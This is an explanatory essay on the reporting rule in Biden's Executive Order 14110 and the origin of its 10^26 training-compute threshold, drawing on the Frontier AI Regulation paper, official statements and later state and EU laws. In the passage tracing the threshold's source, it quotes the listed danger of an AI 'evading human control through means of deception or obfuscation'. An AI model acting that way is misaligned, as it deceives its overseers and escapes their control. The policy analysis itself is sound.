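Parts of Mehra's argument don't hold up. She presents the reporting rule as a response to fraud, discrimination, job losses and unlabeled AI content, but the passages she quotes come from the order's opening sections on purpose and principles. The tests named in section 4.2 concern dangers such as bioweapons and hacking. The burden also looks small for a major question. In its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying, and that between zero and fifteen companies were over the thresholds.

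Her point about purpose is harder to answer. If the White House mainly wanted to oversee AI companies, and used the DPA only because it was available, the information was not really for administering the DPA. Commerce offered an answer in the proposed rule, ten months after the signing. It said makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for defense work, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also needed to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons.

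On this reasoning, the reporting rule was an ordinary industrial survey, which section 705 plainly allows. But most of the argument treats AI models as supplies for the military, and only the part about adversaries is close to what Biden said at the signing. This doesn't make the argument false. In an interview with Buchanan about the 2022 limits on chip exports to China, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that the legal justification for a policy need not include every reason officials had in mind. Buchanan replied that the facts behind that justification were indisputable, "and that's kind of all you need". A court might have taken the same view of section 4.2, but the order was revoked before any court ruled on the question.

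Defenders could also say that the order only required information, not a license. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls Biden's use of the act "far more modest" than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to use it, apparently under Title I, to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. But Rozenshtein also notes that Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all. So the critics had some reason to worry about precedent, even if the reporting rule itself was mild.

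### A "non-regulatory" policy?

Section 4.2 made reporting compulsory. Willful refusal to comply with a demand under the DPA is a crime, and Commerce classified its proposed reporting rule as a "significant regulatory action". Buchanan said in mid-2024 that the authority "compels the companies to turn over" safety information. Six months later, in the December 2024 CSIS interview, he described the administration's rules of the road as "non-regulatory, as we've done, no AI regulation", and said it had taken a light touch "including in the executive order". That description was true of the AI Safety Institute, the testing body that Commerce had set up at NIST, where companies took part by choice, but not of section 4.2.

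Buchanan's description is fair if "regulation" means limits on what a company may build or sell, since the order set none. He gave it six weeks before the administration ended. Trump had promised to repeal the order, and Buchanan was arguing that much of its content was not partisan, so he had a reason to make its requirements sound light.

### What became of the duty

Commerce sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. By October, companies had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). Their answers were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much officials learned from them.

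The rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter of large training runs and clusters planned for the next six months, and then to answer its questions within 30 days. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

On June 2, 2026, Trump issued another order on AI, setting up a framework in which developers give federal agencies access to certain advanced models 30 days before release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the order as formally voluntary but broader in reach than Biden's. Its text leaves companies free to refuse and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Biden had compelled companies to report on their models but had not asked for the models themselves.

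## Where did the 10^26 threshold come from?

The reporting rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The figure appears in a policy paper from July 2023, in Senate testimony from September, and in the order six weeks later. Officials explained why they wanted a threshold above every existing model, but none of them seems to have explained publicly why they chose exactly 10^26.

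### The order's three numbers

The order defines a dual-use foundation model by its dangerous abilities, which nobody can observe before the model exists. Commerce therefore had to write technical conditions that a company could check in advance. Until it did, the White House set three interim numbers:

- For models in general, more than 10^26 operations in training.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations.
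- For computing clusters, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in machines that share one data center and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The figures for models are total numbers of operations, while the figure for clusters is a number of operations per second. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares a model's training compute to the distance a car has traveled. FLOP per second would be the car's speed.

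Journalists often confuse a total number of operations with a speed. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report from 2024, describes the threshold as "100 septillion calculations each second". CIO Dive had made the same mistake when Biden signed the order. A speed of 10^26 operations per second would be a million times the order's threshold for clusters, and would require about 50 billion of the best AI chips of 2023. The error is easy to make because people write "FLOPs" for a total and "FLOPS" for a speed. The order's phrase "quantity of computing power" adds to the confusion.

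### What 10^26 operations amount to

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training it. The standard approximation is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

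Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.1 × 10^13), or about 2 × 10^25, operations. GPT-4 took roughly that many, according to leaked information that Paul Scharre cited in CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), an annotated copy of the order. The 10^26 threshold was five times that. A developer could reach it with, for example, 700 billion parameters and 24 trillion tokens.

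Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run at the threshold in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. Clark assumed that a well-run training job gets 40 percent of that, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip per hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark then added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs, which raised the total to $104 million. With Nvidia's older A100 chips, the cost was $119 million before adding anything for bugs and failed runs.

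A cluster at the order's limit of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days, to train a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations. No real cluster runs at its full theoretical speed for that long. Tim Fist, another CNAS commentator, estimated that such a cluster would have around 50,000 top chips and take about 40 days at 30 percent utilization.

So the two thresholds fit together reasonably well, but a developer could train the same model on half as many chips in about 80 days. An American company that did this would still have had to report the model. A foreign customer of an American cloud provider might not have appeared in any report, because the interim conditions for the planned cloud rules required both a model above 10^26 and a cluster above 10^20. Fist noticed on reading the order that a foreign developer could avoid being reported by renting a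 smaller cluster and training for longer.

### From a paper's example to a legal line

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) examined how a law could identify potentially dangerous models before anyone trained them. Its 24 authors, including Fist, came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. They said they had no reliable way to predict which models would have dangerous abilities. In an appendix, they wrote that one simple option was to presume that any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute might have such abilities, and they gave 10^26 FLOP as an example.

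The paper also used this number as the upper limit of an exemption, so developers of smaller models, including academics, would know for certain that the rules did not apply to them. By the paper's estimate, a model at the threshold would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone, close to Clark's later figure.

The paper's reasons for using compute as the measure are mostly practical. Models trained with more compute tend to have broader and stronger abilities. Compute is easy to count, and because it is expensive, developers plan its use carefully and know before training whether a model will cross a threshold. Companies that can pay for that much compute also have the money to comply with the rules.

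Anderljung and colleagues also noted that as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so models below a fixed threshold become more likely to be dangerous. They suggested a threshold that falls by formula as new models do better on standard tests, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. Another problem was that a developer could release a model just below the threshold and someone else could train it further, taking it over the threshold. One possible solution, they wrote, was to set some minimal requirements for openly releasing models within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold. The order includes neither the formula nor these requirements.

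Jeff Alstott of RAND, whose part in the drafting is disputed, gave the same figure to a Senate subcommittee on September 19. He suggested that security requirements could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". He didn't say where he got the number.

The documents' wording is better evidence than their dates that one led to the next. The dates alone don't show this, because 10^26 may simply have been the figure that people in the field used by the summer of 2023. The paper lists four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, spreading tailored disinformation, offensive hacking, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has three examples, which are the paper's first, third and fourth in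 the same sequence, and the last has the phrase "through means of deception or obfuscation".

Two groups are unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently. Somebody who worked on the order's text had probably read the paper, or a document that borrowed from it. Alstott's testimony doesn't contain the phrase, so it can't have been the only link, although RAND could have used the paper in other material it sent to the White House. This makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that the number reached the order the same way as the phrase.

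The order's other two numbers are harder to trace. Alstott's example of a cluster that should be reported had more than 10,000 advanced chips. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the order's 10^20 threshold. Alstott proposed no separate threshold for biological models, and Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left such narrow models to other rules, so whoever chose the order's 10^23 threshold for biological models used another source or worked it out themselves.

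The reason for a separate biological threshold is clearer, because a specialized model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Fist mentioned a 2022 experiment in which researchers ran a drug-discovery AI system "in reverse". It produced over 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons.

### Why just above GPT-4?

On a press call about the order, a senior official said the threshold would not cover any system on the market, as far as the official knew, and was aimed at "the next generation of models". MeriTalk's *White House Acting Aggressively to Fulfill AI EO* also quotes the official as saying the threshold would not cover systems trained by "graduate students or even professors". Administration officials gave Scharre the same account of its purpose.

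The assurance about professors is more likely to hold for general models than for biological ones. At Clark's prices, 10^23 operations, the threshold for biological models, cost about $70,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. However, the order required only companies to report models.

A threshold just above GPT-4's training compute spared companies from filing reports on products they were already selling, and the government from having to decide whether GPT-4 was dangerous. According to CIO Dive, officials had not considered restrictions on systems that were already public. The threshold also gave Commerce some time before the first model crossed it. Scharre wrote that the compute behind large models was doubling roughly every ten months. At that rate, the fivefold increase from GPT-4 to 10^26 would take about 23 months. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023,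 the largest models would have reached the threshold in early 2025, around the time Trump revoked the order.

The high threshold may also have limited opposition. *On the Executive Order*, a commentary posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a complaint that 10^26 was "extremely high for a reporting requirement". It replies that a rule immediately affecting companies beyond the major labs would have met a very bad reaction, and that the administration would have been hard to persuade. This is an outsider's guess about the politics, but it is plausible because critics already suspected that AI regulation would favor the biggest companies.

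This explains why the threshold was above 2 × 10^25, but not why it was 10^26. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would also have been above every model on the market, as far as anyone knew. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls the threshold arbitrary. The most likely explanation is that 10^26 was the next power of ten above GPT-4's training compute, and people the White House listened to were already using that figure.

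In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan traced his conviction that compute mattered to research published in 2020 on scaling laws, the regular way in which models improve as developers train them with more compute. In summer 2020, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He also said in the interview that, with hindsight, the administration would have chosen a different technical parameter for its limits on chip exports to China, and that "I'd love mulligans" on such choices. The order's drafters also had to turn a general idea about compute into one number.

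### Does compute measure danger?

Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such thresholds as a proxy for risk. She called those then in force "shortsighted". Hooker had been one of 24 people listed as authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, though the paper notes that being listed did not mean endorsing every claim in it.

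Her objection is strong against any claim that danger begins at 10^26. More compute reliably lowers a model's prediction error, but particular abilities can appear unexpectedly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions were almost useless at arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. That jump was not predictable in advance. In 2023, it was similarly unknown how much compute would make a model useful to someone building a bioweapon. The paper supports thresholds but concludes that they should only be used to choose which models to examine more closely. The order used its threshold in roughly this way, since crossing it led only to reports.

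Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told the Associated Press that the metric had emerged in "good faith" but was already becoming obsolete, because developers were doing more with smaller models. He also thought it was a poor measure of harm, because a modest model that millions of people use may affect society far more than a huge experimental one. That is true, but section 4.2 dealt with weapons, hacking and loss of control. Harms such as discrimination came under other parts of the order, which had no compute threshold.

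Biden's order allowed developers to train models above the threshold but required them to report information about those models to the government. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do", and asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. His objection would be a serious problem for a ban.

Two supporters of California's SB 1047, a bill that used the same number, defended it in the report KSL carried. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, said that by general consensus a count of operations was "sort of the best thing we have". He granted that the thresholds didn't capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought it "a poor argument" to conclude that they should do nothing. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, valued the threshold because it excluded models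 that people had already tested and that, on the evidence at the time, could not cause critical harm. His argument works for the models that existed in 2024, but it doesn't show that a later model would be safe if it stayed under the threshold because its developer had found a better method.

The order required Commerce to update the conditions "as needed on a regular basis", which Scharre considered a reply to the complaint that any fixed number would become outdated. Commerce got no further than one proposal, a draft rule of September 2024 that kept the thresholds of 10^26 for models and 10^20 for clusters and raised only the networking speed, from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

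### How the number has aged

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test it, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. This threshold was below the estimate for GPT-4, so it covered models already on the market from the start. Clark estimated that training a model past it would cost about $10 million including overruns, much less than for the US threshold, and predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

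The EU also counts training compute differently. Estimates usually cover only the final run of the main training stage, but the AI Act includes later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. Order 14110 doesn't specify which of these operations count, and the omission matters more as developers use more compute in the later stages.

Lawmakers in California and New York reused the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047 combined it with a training cost of at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later, after the order had been revoked, he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which also defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations but includes later fine-tuning in the count. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025,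 uses the same figure.

Algorithms have meanwhile improved quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year, or 216-fold over the three years since the signing. At that rate, a developer in late 2026 could match a 10^26 model of late 2023 with about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, or roughly $320,000 of chip time at Clark's prices. Such estimates are uncertain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which efficiency doubles every nine months, or 16-fold over three years, so the same match would take about 6 × 10^24 operations. On either estimate, a model well below the threshold in 2026 could match one at the threshold in 2023.

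A regulator therefore has to choose whether the threshold should mark a fixed level of danger or pick out the few leading developers. For the first purpose, it should have fallen steeply, and by now it might cover many of the small companies and academics whom the drafters wanted to leave alone. For the second, it should stay near the top of the range of training compute, which works only as long as the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute.

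A fixed compute threshold can miss some frontier models, as Anthropic's 2026 releases show. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The order's original threshold would not have covered those models. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.
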